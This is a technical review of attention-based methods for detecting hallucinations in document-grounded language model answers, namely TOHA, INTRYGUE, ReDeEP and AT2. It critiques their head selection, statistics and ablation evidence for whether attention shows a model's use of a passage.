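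### TOHA: how firmly the answer attaches to the prompt

TOHA (topology-based hallucination detector) uses only attention weights. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Yugay and colleagues, 2025) treats a head's attention map as a graph whose points are tokens. The link between two tokens has length $1-a$, where $a$ is the attention weight between them, so stronger attention means a shorter link. The final version, by Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL.

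The method sets the length of every link within the prompt to zero, so the prompt acts as a single block. It then finds the shortest set of links that connects every response token to this block, either directly or through other response tokens. The total length of these links is the divergence, and the head's score is the divergence divided by the number of response tokens. The term "divergence" comes from topology, where researchers gradually raise a distance threshold and record when separate clusters merge.

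Take a prompt with tokens $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a response with tokens $r_1$ and $r_2$. The table gives a head's attention weights in two cases, excluding each token's weight on itself.

| Case | $r_1$ to $p_1$ | $r_1$ to $p_2$ | $r_2$ to $p_1$ | $r_2$ to $p_2$ | $r_2$ to $r_1$ | Shortest links | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly attached | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.35 |
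| Loosely attached | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 + 0.4 | 0.60 |

In both cases, $r_2$ joins the prompt through $r_1$. The score rises in the second case because $r_1$ attends less to the prompt. Bazarova and colleagues prove that if no attention weight changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the score changes by at most $\varepsilon$.

The score differs from context share in two ways. First, it depends on the strongest links, not on total attention. A response token that spreads its attention evenly over a 400-token document has a context share of 1, but each of its links to the document has a length of 0.9975, so it counts as almost detached. Second, response tokens can attach to each other. In a 20-token answer, the first token's largest weight on a prompt token might be 0.2, and each later token might put 0.9 on the token before it. The score is then (0.8 + 19 × 0.1)/20 = 0.135, so the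 answer looks firmly attached although only the first token has a notable link to the prompt.

### How labels choose TOHA's heads

TOHA computes every head's score on a small set of labeled responses. It ranks the heads by their average score on hallucinated responses minus their average on faithful ones. Starting from the top, it adds one head at a time, up to six, and keeps the number that gives the best AUROC on the same examples. The final detector is the plain average of those heads' scores.

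Bazarova and colleagues used 100 labeled examples to choose heads and found that 50 work nearly as well. Both are small samples for choosing among a thousand heads. With 50 hallucinated and 50 faithful examples, the AUROC of a useless head has a standard error of about 0.058, so the best of 1,024 independent useless heads would reach about 0.69 by chance. With 25 of each, it would reach about 0.77. The problem is smaller in practice because real heads are correlated, and the published scores come from separate test data. But where the true signal is weak, some heads may still be chosen by chance.

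Across five models, TOHA scored 0.79 to 0.92 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, and 0.77 to 0.96 on SQuAD. It did worse on summaries, scoring 0.65 to 0.69 on XSum. On the two parts of RAGTruth, which cover three of the models, it scored 0.65 to 0.76 on questions from MS MARCO and 0.56 to 0.60 on news summaries.

The way Bazarova and colleagues labeled answers may explain part of the difference. On CoQA and SQuAD, they counted an answer as faithful if it matched the reference answer exactly, and as hallucinated if it overlapped little with the reference and GPT-4o confirmed the error. They appear to have dropped most answers in between. SQuAD's reference answers are phrases from the passage, so the answers labeled faithful are too, which favors a detector that relies on copying. RAGTruth, by contrast, has human labels for responses of every kind.

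The heads seem to transfer between datasets. In Mistral-7B, the heads that best separated faithful from hallucinated responses on MS MARCO also did so on CoQA. When Bazarova and colleagues ranked heads by attention entropy instead, the best heads on MS MARCO did not carry over to CoQA. Their significance tests are less informative. They found no significant loss when they scored news summaries or XSum with heads chosen on another dataset, but TOHA already does poorly on those tasks, so its performance had little room to drop.

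Bazarova and colleagues also applied the same selection procedure to the lookback ratio. With Llama-2-7B, the selected heads' ratio scored 0.76 on CoQA and 0.59 on XSum, compared with 0.90 and 0.68 for TOHA. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar. When both methods used labels equally, the strongest links were therefore more informative than the average attention on each side.

### Finding the heads without labels

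Many of the heads that TOHA selects are among the model's 25 strongest copying heads. Bazarova and colleagues therefore tested a variant that uses no labeled examples and averages the scores of the four strongest copying heads. The table compares AUROCs and includes as a baseline maximum entropy, a standard score based on next-token probabilities.

| Score | CoQA, Llama-2-7B | MS MARCO, Llama-2-7B | CoQA, Mistral-7B | MS MARCO, Mistral-7B |
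|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOHA, heads chosen with labels | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| TOHA, four copying heads | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Choosing heads without labels barely reduces detection performance for Llama-2-7B, but reduces it by 0.10 to 0.12 for Mistral-7B. On MS MARCO, the label-free variant does slightly worse than maximum entropy, which doesn't need attention weights.

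Bazarova and colleagues report that the selected heads often attend strongly to the first token during hallucinations and less so during faithful answers, which is hard to reconcile with their formula. The first token is part of the prompt and a typical attention sink. If TOHA counts it as prompt, a weight of 0.9 on it gives a link of length 0.1, so a hallucinated answer should look firmly attached. In the selected heads, however, hallucinated answers look less firmly attached than faithful ones. Either the calculation leaves out the first token, or copying in these heads produces even stronger links than the sink does.

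### INTRYGUE: when copying makes a model look uncertain

*INTRYGUE* (Bazarova, Volodichev et al., 2026) uses the attention to sinks directly. It studies induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a document mentions the Eiffel Tower and the model has just written "Eiffel", an induction head attends to the word after the earlier "Eiffel". Induction heads are defined by where they attend, while copying heads are defined by their effect on the output, and many heads are both.

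Finding induction heads requires no labels and no real text. The model reads a random sequence of $L$ tokens twice in a row. The induction score is the average weight that each token in the second copy gives to the token that followed it in the first:

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} a_{L+j,\;1+j}$$

An induction head that finds nothing to continue tends to fall back on a sink. To detect this, INTRYGUE averages the attention that each token receives over the response and takes the highest average, called the sink rate:

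$$s = \max_{j}\ \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{t} a_{t,j}$$

The sum runs over response tokens, and $n_j$ is the number of them that can attend to token $j$. Suppose a head copies five document tokens in turn, with a weight of 0.8 on the current one and 0.05 on each of the others. Each document token then averages 0.2, so the sink rate is 0.2. If the head instead keeps a weight of 0.8 on the start marker throughout, the sink rate is 0.8. TOHA would score both cases 0.2 if it counted the marker as part of the prompt. The sink rate differs between the two cases because it averages attention over the response before measuring concentration, as the 2022 score for translations does.

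That advantage disappears for very short answers. For a one-token answer, the sink rate is the largest attention weight, whether it falls on the right word or on a line break. This may be why the lowest sink rate among Llama-2-13B's induction heads reached an AUROC of 0.72 on MS MARCO, where answers are long, but only 0.64 on CoQA, where they are often a few tokens.

### Entropy neurons

*INTRYGUE* mainly claims that copying affects a model's confidence in two opposite ways. Induction heads raise the probability of the right word, but they also activate *entropy neurons*, units in the last feed-forward network that lower the model's confidence without favoring any word. These neurons lengthen the model's internal vector in a direction that barely affects the choice between words. The model then rescales the vector to a standard size, which shrinks all the differences between word scores.

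If two possible words score 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the entropy is 0.37 nats. If the rescaling halves the scores, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, and the entropy rises to 0.58 nats. The same word is still more likely, but a detector that flags high entropy could now wrongly flag a correct answer copied from the document.

Some good evidence links induction heads to entropy neurons. In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, most of the 15 entropy neurons examined were more active when the sink rate was low, meaning the induction heads were copying. Disabling induction heads also reduced the neurons' activity in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whereas disabling random heads had no consistent effect.

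The last step is less clear. If entropy neurons raise entropy, disabling them should lower it. The values that Bazarova and colleagues plot fit this theory. Their figure shows entropy before minus entropy after, and the differences are positive, which would mean that entropy fell. But they write in the text that entropy increased, and they conclude in the caption that the neurons inflate *confidence*, neither of which fits the theory.

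The two effects are also unequal. When Bazarova and colleagues disabled ten induction heads on correct CoQA answers, entropy rose sharply, and far more than when they disabled ten random heads. On balance, induction heads make a model more certain of a copied answer. The neurons may weaken this effect, but the experiment doesn't show that copying makes correct answers look more uncertain overall.

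### Gating the entropy

INTRYGUE multiplies an entropy score by a sink rate. If $s_1,\dots,s_k$ are the sink rates of the $k$ strongest induction heads and $e_1,\dots,e_n$ are the entropies of the next-token probabilities at each step of the response, then

$$\text{INTRYGUE} = f(s_1,\dots,s_k)\cdot g(e_1,\dots,e_n)$$

The *min-max* version uses the lowest sink rate and the highest entropy. The *mean* version averages both. An answer with an entropy of 2 nats scores 0.4 if the heads are copying and the sink rate is 0.2, but 1.6 if the sink rate is 0.8.

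Bazarova and colleagues tested six models with 4 to 13 billion parameters. All six answered CoQA questions and summarized XSum articles, but the two parts of RAGTruth had labeled responses from only three of the models. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the models.

| Score | MS MARCO | News summaries | CoQA | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTRYGUE, min-max | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| INTRYGUE, mean | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
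| Highest token entropy | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| ReDeEP | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Gating helps most on MS MARCO, where it raises the score for highest token entropy from 0.65 to 0.74. On CoQA, the mean version scores only 0.01 better than length-normalized entropy, so correcting for copying hardly matters there. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which was typically 0.03 to 0.07.

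RAUQ scored below chance on CoQA for all six models, at 0.35 to 0.45. This may be partly because Bazarova and colleagues used the blending weight meant for base models, although all six are instruction-tuned.

Part of *INTRYGUE*'s lead on long responses could also come from length, because the highest entropy in a response tends to rise with the number of tokens. *INTRYGUE* has no baseline that uses only length. For Llama-2-13B, the min-max version scores 0.73 on MS MARCO, which is no better than the 0.75 that Agnimo and colleagues got from the token count alone on RAGTruth as a whole, though the two figures cover different data.

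### Closed-book uncertainty scores when a document is supplied

Bazarova and colleagues argue that entropy-based scores, which researchers have mostly tested on closed-book questions, are unreliable when the prompt contains a document. However, length-normalized entropy averaged 0.79 on CoQA, where every question comes with a passage. It did poorly on the other three benchmarks, where responses are longer, so long responses may be a bigger problem than the passage. None of the experiments removes the document, so they can't show that entropy would have worked better without one.

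They also point to CoQA answers that entropy flagged and the sink rate did not. For Qwen3-8B, only 8.1% of these answers were hallucinated, about half the 14.6% rate across all its CoQA answers. The sink rate therefore adds information, but the 8.1% figure is weaker evidence of false uncertainty than it seems, because most flags would have been wrong even if entropy had picked answers at random.

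Copying changes entropy through both the induction heads and the entropy neurons, so a threshold set on closed-book questions may not suit answers based on a document. Anyone who moves an uncertainty score to a system that supplies documents should choose the threshold again, using examples with the kind of documents that system supplies.

Applying these detectors to answers given without a document is even less promising. The sink rate could then show only whether the model is repeating the question or its own answer, and TOHA would measure attachment to the question. ReDeEP's context score would have nothing to compare the answer with. Its parametric score could still be computed, but none of these studies tested the three detectors on closed-book factual errors. As Bazarova and colleagues stress, even with a document, a low INTRYGUE score indicates only that the answer follows the passage,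 and the passage may be false.

### ReDeEP's score in three studies

On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the TOHA study reports an AUROC of 0.71 for TOHA and 0.49 for ReDeEP. Semantic entropy and another sampling method each reached 0.70, so TOHA's main advantage over them there is speed. The comparison with ReDeEP depends on how well each method was tuned. TOHA's heads were chosen using labeled examples, but the study doesn't describe how ReDeEP's heads, layers and weights were chosen. The table shows how much ReDeEP's AUROC varies between studies.

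| Data and model | Sun and colleagues | Bazarova and colleagues, TOHA | Bazarova and colleagues, INTRYGUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.73 to 0.75 | 0.68 | – |
| All of RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.77 | – |
| MS MARCO, Mistral-7B | – | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| MS MARCO, Llama-2-7B | – | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| MS MARCO, Llama-2-13B | – | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA, Mistral-7B | – | 0.49 | – |
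| HotpotQA, Llama-2-13B | – | 0.62 | – |

ReDeEP scored 0.54 for Mistral-7B on MS MARCO in one study and 0.72 in the other, although both drew on the same benchmark and share several authors. *INTRYGUE* tuned ReDeEP on labels for whole responses, to match how it evaluated the detectors. The test splits may also differ, but the 0.18 gap is more than twice the 0.07 that separates TOHA from the best competing method on some tasks. ReDeEP's 0.49 on HotpotQA may therefore reflect poor settings as much as a weakness of the method.

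In the TOHA study, TOHA scores 0.70 and 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole for the two Llama-2 models, only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than ReDeEP. Both scores are below the best that Sun and colleagues report for ReDeEP, so it's unclear which method is better when both are well tuned.

### Which of them are training-free

| Detector | What the labels decide | Labeled examples used |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | Number of heads, feed-forward layers, weight of each score | A validation set for each dataset |
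| TOHA | Which heads, and how many | 100, though 50 may be enough |
| TOHA with copying heads | Nothing, if the number of heads is fixed at four | None |
| INTRYGUE | Number of induction heads | 40% of each dataset, for validation |

ReDeEP should not be called training-free. Sun and colleagues describe $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as regression coefficients, and choosing them on labeled data for each model and dataset amounts to fitting a small classifier.

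TOHA is training-free in the sense that it uses a fixed formula with no fitted coefficients. But it uses labels to select a few heads out of a thousand and to ensure that their scores all shift in the same direction when an answer is unfaithful, which is much of what training a classifier would do. Only the variant with copying heads works without labels, and it loses much of TOHA's accuracy on Mistral-7B.

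INTRYGUE best fits the term "training-free". It finds its heads with random text, its direction follows from the theory, and its results barely changed with the number of heads, so a user could fix that number in advance. The user still has to choose between its two versions. Bazarova and colleagues recommend min-max for long responses and the mean for short ones. Applying this rule requires no labels, but they arrived at it by comparing results on the same four benchmarks.

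## Whether attention to a passage shows that the model used it

Detectors that measure attention to a document assume that the passages a model attends to are the ones that influence its output. Researchers can test this by ablation, removing a passage and measuring how much less likely the model's original response becomes. If the probability barely changes, the passage had little influence on the response, even if it received a lot of attention.

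### Removing parts of the document

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) compared attention with ablation in Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and three question-answering datasets. They split each document into sentences or single tokens and dropped each piece with probability one half by blocking attention to it in every layer and head. They then recalculated the probability of the model's original response to the full document.

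The simplest attention score for a piece of text adds up the weights on its tokens and averages this sum over the response tokens and all heads. If the piece were the whole document, the score would be the average context share. Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), instead learns a coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head:

$$\tau_s = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{h,s}$$

where $a_{h,s}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to piece $s$, averaged over the response. Equal coefficients give the plain average. AT2 learns its coefficients from 2,000 examples with 32 random ablations each, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model. It needs no hallucination labels, but it isn't training-free.

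Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two metrics. The *top-k drop* is the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the $k$ highest-scoring pieces. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) is the rank correlation, across many random ablations, between the summed scores of the remaining pieces and the actual probability of the response.

Suppose a document has three sentences, A, B and C, and only A contains the answer. Plain attention gives them scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, while learned coefficients give 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2.

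| Sentences kept | Probability of the response | Sum of plain scores | Sum of learned scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B and C | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The LDS is −0.4 for plain attention and 1 for the learned scores. Suppose the response has a probability of 0.85 with the full document. The top-1 drop is then 0.06 when B is removed, as plain attention selects, and 2.14 when A is removed, as the learned scores select.

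In the experiments, AT2 consistently beat the plain average, which did especially badly for Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 did about as well as methods that run many ablations for every new response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show these results only in charts, but Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, give figures for a very similar method. They removed regions of an image instead of pieces of a document. These are their averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

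| Score | LDS | Top-5 drop |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Attention averaged over heads | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Attention with learned coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Random scores probably reach 0.31 because they are all positive, so keeping more of the image raises both the sum of the scores and the probability of the response. Against that baseline, an LDS of 0.40 for plain attention is poor. Plain attention scored 0.40 or 0.41 on the other three models.

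Attention heads differ greatly in what they attend to. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini lists the lengths of a football player's three field goals. Head 4 in layer 19 attends to the three numbers in the article, while two other heads attend to unrelated text. *RCStat* (2025) shows one head focusing on the right number while another in the same layer spreads its attention over irrelevant tokens.

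Even a perfect LDS would not show that context share measures how much a response depends on its document. The LDS compares ablations of the same response, so multiplying all the scores for that response by ten leaves it unchanged. AT2's training objective also ignores scale, because it is a correlation computed separately for each example. The coefficients are therefore trained to identify which part of a document mattered, but a hallucination detector has to compare one response with another.

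### One head that points to the answer

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for the few heads through which a passage affects the answer, instead of learning a coefficient for every head. They wrote passages with altered facts for 1,000 questions. One passage moves the mountain Vinson Massif from Antarctica to Africa, so a model that answers "Africa" must have used the passage.

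Basu and colleagues then ran the model on a version with unrelated names in the passage and question. They copied the output of one head from this corrupted run into the original run, kept all other components at their original values, and measured the probability of the original answer. Replacing about ten heads this way lowered the average probability to below 0.05. They call such heads, together with other important components, a circuit. Disabling this circuit in Llama-3-8B cut accuracy on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages contain substituted answers, from 0.84 to 0.12.

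One head in the circuit had very low attention entropy over the passage and focused on the answer. Basu and colleagues used this head to identify sources by picking the sentence where its attention peaked as the model wrote each answer token. The table shows how well the picked sentences match the annotated supporting sentences in HotpotQA, as an F1 score where 1 is perfect. A hop is a step that combines facts from different places.

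| Model | One hop | Two hops | Five hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

The one-hop scores were about 20% better than those of the alternatives, which included gradients and a separate sentence-similarity model. But on yes-or-no questions, F1 was only 0.14. It rose to 0.48 when the prompt also asked for supporting words. The head seems to locate text that the model is about to copy, so it helps little when the answer is a "yes" that isn't in the passage.

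The same head also attends to the passage when the model answers from memory. In a second set of passages, Basu and colleagues replaced the answer with a dash, as in "Located in —". The model answered "Antarctica" from memory, but the head still attended strongly to the dash. High attention therefore shows that the model found where the answer should be, but not that it took its answer from the passage.

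This case is unusual because the passage contained no competing answer to copy. Raising attention can still change the source of an answer, even though the model's ordinary attention doesn't reliably show that source. When Basu and colleagues multiplied the strongest attention scores on the passage by ten in three layers, the model switched from its memory to the passage in 92% of cases.

### What responds when a sentence disappears

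Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, removed one sentence at a time and measured the change in all the next-token probabilities, not just those of the tokens in the response. For a response of $n$ tokens, the score of sentence $c$ is

$$J(c) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{JSD}\big(p_t^{\text{full}},\ p_t^{\text{without } c}\big)$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Choosing the sentence with the highest score matched the annotated evidence more often than the alternatives did, by about 10.7% on average.

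They then converted the output of every head and feed-forward network into word probabilities and compared these with and without that sentence. The largest changes were mainly in the higher layers for heads, and in the middle and higher layers for feed-forward networks.

A component that responds strongly may only be passing on information that an earlier layer extracted from the passage. A head's output can also change because the vectors it combines change, not only because its attention weights do. The study therefore shows where a sentence has effects, but not that attention weights measure those effects.

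The evidence that these heads matter is also fairly weak. Masking the ten most responsive heads changed the model's output by 2.23 on the Jensen–Shannon measure, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The difference of 0.70 is smaller than the margin of 0.76 that Li and colleagues report for the random heads. They also compare the ranking of layers with a second measure, but the printed rank correlations are all above 6, and a correlation can't exceed 1.

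Li and colleagues suggest that if removing any single sentence has almost no effect, the model either answered from memory or received irrelevant passages. The document may also repeat itself. If two sentences give the same fact, the answer might have a probability of 0.9 with either or both and 0.1 with neither. Removing one at a time would then wrongly suggest that the document had no influence. AT2's random ablations avoid this problem because they remove both sentences a quarter of the time.

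### When the document repeats what the model knows

A model may have memorized a fact that the passage also states, and ablating the passage doesn't remove that memory. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.95 with the passage. If the model hasn't memorized the fact, removing the passage might reduce the probability to 0.05, a log-probability drop of 2.94. If it has, the probability might fall only to 0.94, a drop of 0.01. The passage supports the answer equally well in both cases, and the model may have used it in the second case too.

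Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four attribution methods on this problem. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions came with six passages, three from that collection and three from texts left out of the fine-tuning. The task was to tell from a method's scores which passages had been used in the fine-tuning.

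All four methods performed close to chance. The best one classified 52% of passages correctly, where guessing gives 50%. No other threshold would have helped much, since the AUROCs were also near 0.5. Three of the methods, ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, measure how removing text changes the probability of the response. The fourth, TokenShapley, compares the model's hidden states.

Fine-tuning also changed which passages ranked as most important. The overlap between a method's rankings before and after was 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Yet ContextCite had an LDS of 0.77 to 0.97 on five standard datasets. A method can therefore predict the effects of ablation very well and still fail to separate the document from memory.

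The near-chance classification may partly come from how Trinh and colleagues chose the test questions. They kept only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any passages and that the original model got wrong. Because the fine-tuned model can already answer these questions, removing an unfamiliar passage from the six may have as little effect as removing a familiar one. The labels also record which collection a passage came from, not whether the model had learned its contents.

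None of the four methods uses attention weights, so the study doesn't test attention directly. AT2 would probably have the same difficulty, because it learns to predict the effects of ablation. Plain attention might behave differently, since a head can attend to a passage the model could answer without, but that attention wouldn't show whether the answer came from the passage or from memory.

### False alarms and missed errors

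A correct answer from memory can cause a false alarm. If a passage includes the fact that Google was founded in 1998 and the model gives that year from memory, the answer is faithful, but a detector may flag it because its context share is low. In cases of content misuse, the context share looks normal, so the detector misses the error.

A simple model shows how much these two cases can matter. Suppose that context share is either low or normal, and the detector flags every output with a low share. If a fraction $d$ of the unfaithful outputs and a fraction $m$ of the faithful ones have a low share, then

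$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + d - m)$$

The fractions in the table are invented for illustration.

| Data | Unfaithful outputs with low share ($d$) | Faithful outputs with low share ($m$) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts, errors mostly from ignoring the document | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Well-known facts, errors mostly from ignoring the document | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Well-known facts, errors mostly from misreading the document | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

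The same detector can thus work on one dataset and give reversed results on another, even if context share perfectly measures how much the model used the document. The model's memory probably often overlaps with the document on well-known facts, since GPT-4o could answer nearly all of Ming and colleagues' science questions without a passage.

### What an attention weight leaves out

Token $j$ contributes $a_j v_j$ to a head's output, where $a_j$ is its attention weight and $v_j$ is its value vector. The contribution therefore depends on the length of the value vector as well as the weight. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 3 contributes one of length 0.3, five times as long. Attention sinks are the extreme case because they receive large weights but often have short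 value vectors.

The attention weight also does not reflect what the value vector contains. If two tokens have equal weights and opposite value vectors, their contributions cancel out. A large contribution may also affect the grammar of a sentence without affecting the fact it states. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Jain and Wallace that attention weights can often change substantially with little effect on a model's output.

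Information also moves between tokens from layer to layer. Suppose that in one layer the last word of the question puts 0.8 of its attention on the passage. In the next layer, the token that produces the answer puts 0.9 of its attention on that word and 0.1 directly on the passage. The context share in the second layer is 0.1. Multiplying the weights along the indirect path adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so up to 0.82 of the attention leads back to the passage.

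Attention rollout follows such paths, but it ignores the value vectors and averages over heads before multiplying the attention matrices across layers. *ContextCite* (2024) found that plain averaging did better than rollout in its tests, though averaging worked well for some models and badly for others.

Information doesn't always move ahead of time in this way. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tested whether a 2-billion-parameter model could find a fact hidden in a long text. Blocking attention to the fact while the model generated its answer cut accuracy to 3.7% or less, so this simple copying task required direct attention to the source. Summaries and questions that combine several facts may rely more on indirect paths.

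Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out another limit, which arises because the model computes its attention before it picks a token. If a passage gives a date as 2001 but the model learned 1998 in training, it might assign the two dates probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and sampling could produce either one from the same attention weights.

### Predicting unfaithfulness and measuring use

A statistic can predict unfaithfulness without measuring how much the model used the document. For example, the number of tokens in a response predicted hallucinations fairly well on RAGTruth. Length is a useful predictor as long as longer responses contain more errors, but an instruction to answer in one sentence could make it less predictive without changing how the model uses the document.

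Attention-based detectors can rely on the same kind of regularity, since context share, entropy and the lookback ratio all vary with length or position. Labels alone can't show whether a detector works because it measures use of the document or because it picks up such a regularity.

Some evidence suggests that measures of use carry over better to new data. AT2's coefficients worked about as well when Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned them from a general set of instructions as from the task being tested. By contrast, the lookback-ratio heads that Volodichev and colleagues chose using hallucination labels did no better than chance on other datasets. The two studies differ in their models, data and goals, so the contrast is only suggestive. But a head that copies names from a document may well do so in many tasks, while the link between a head's attention and the errors in one dataset probably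 depends on what causes those errors.

Testing whether context share measures use would require comparing responses. For each response, researchers could record the context share, then block attention to the whole document and measure the resulting fall in log-probability per token. The model shouldn't be able to answer the questions from memory, and the responses should be similar in length. If context share measures use, responses with a higher share should show larger falls.

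A score could fail this test and still predict hallucination labels well. It might be worth using on data like the data it was tuned on, but a new task, model or prompt would require new labeled examples. A score that passed would be more likely to work elsewhere, but it would still wrongly flag correct answers from memory and miss errors the model makes despite using the passage.
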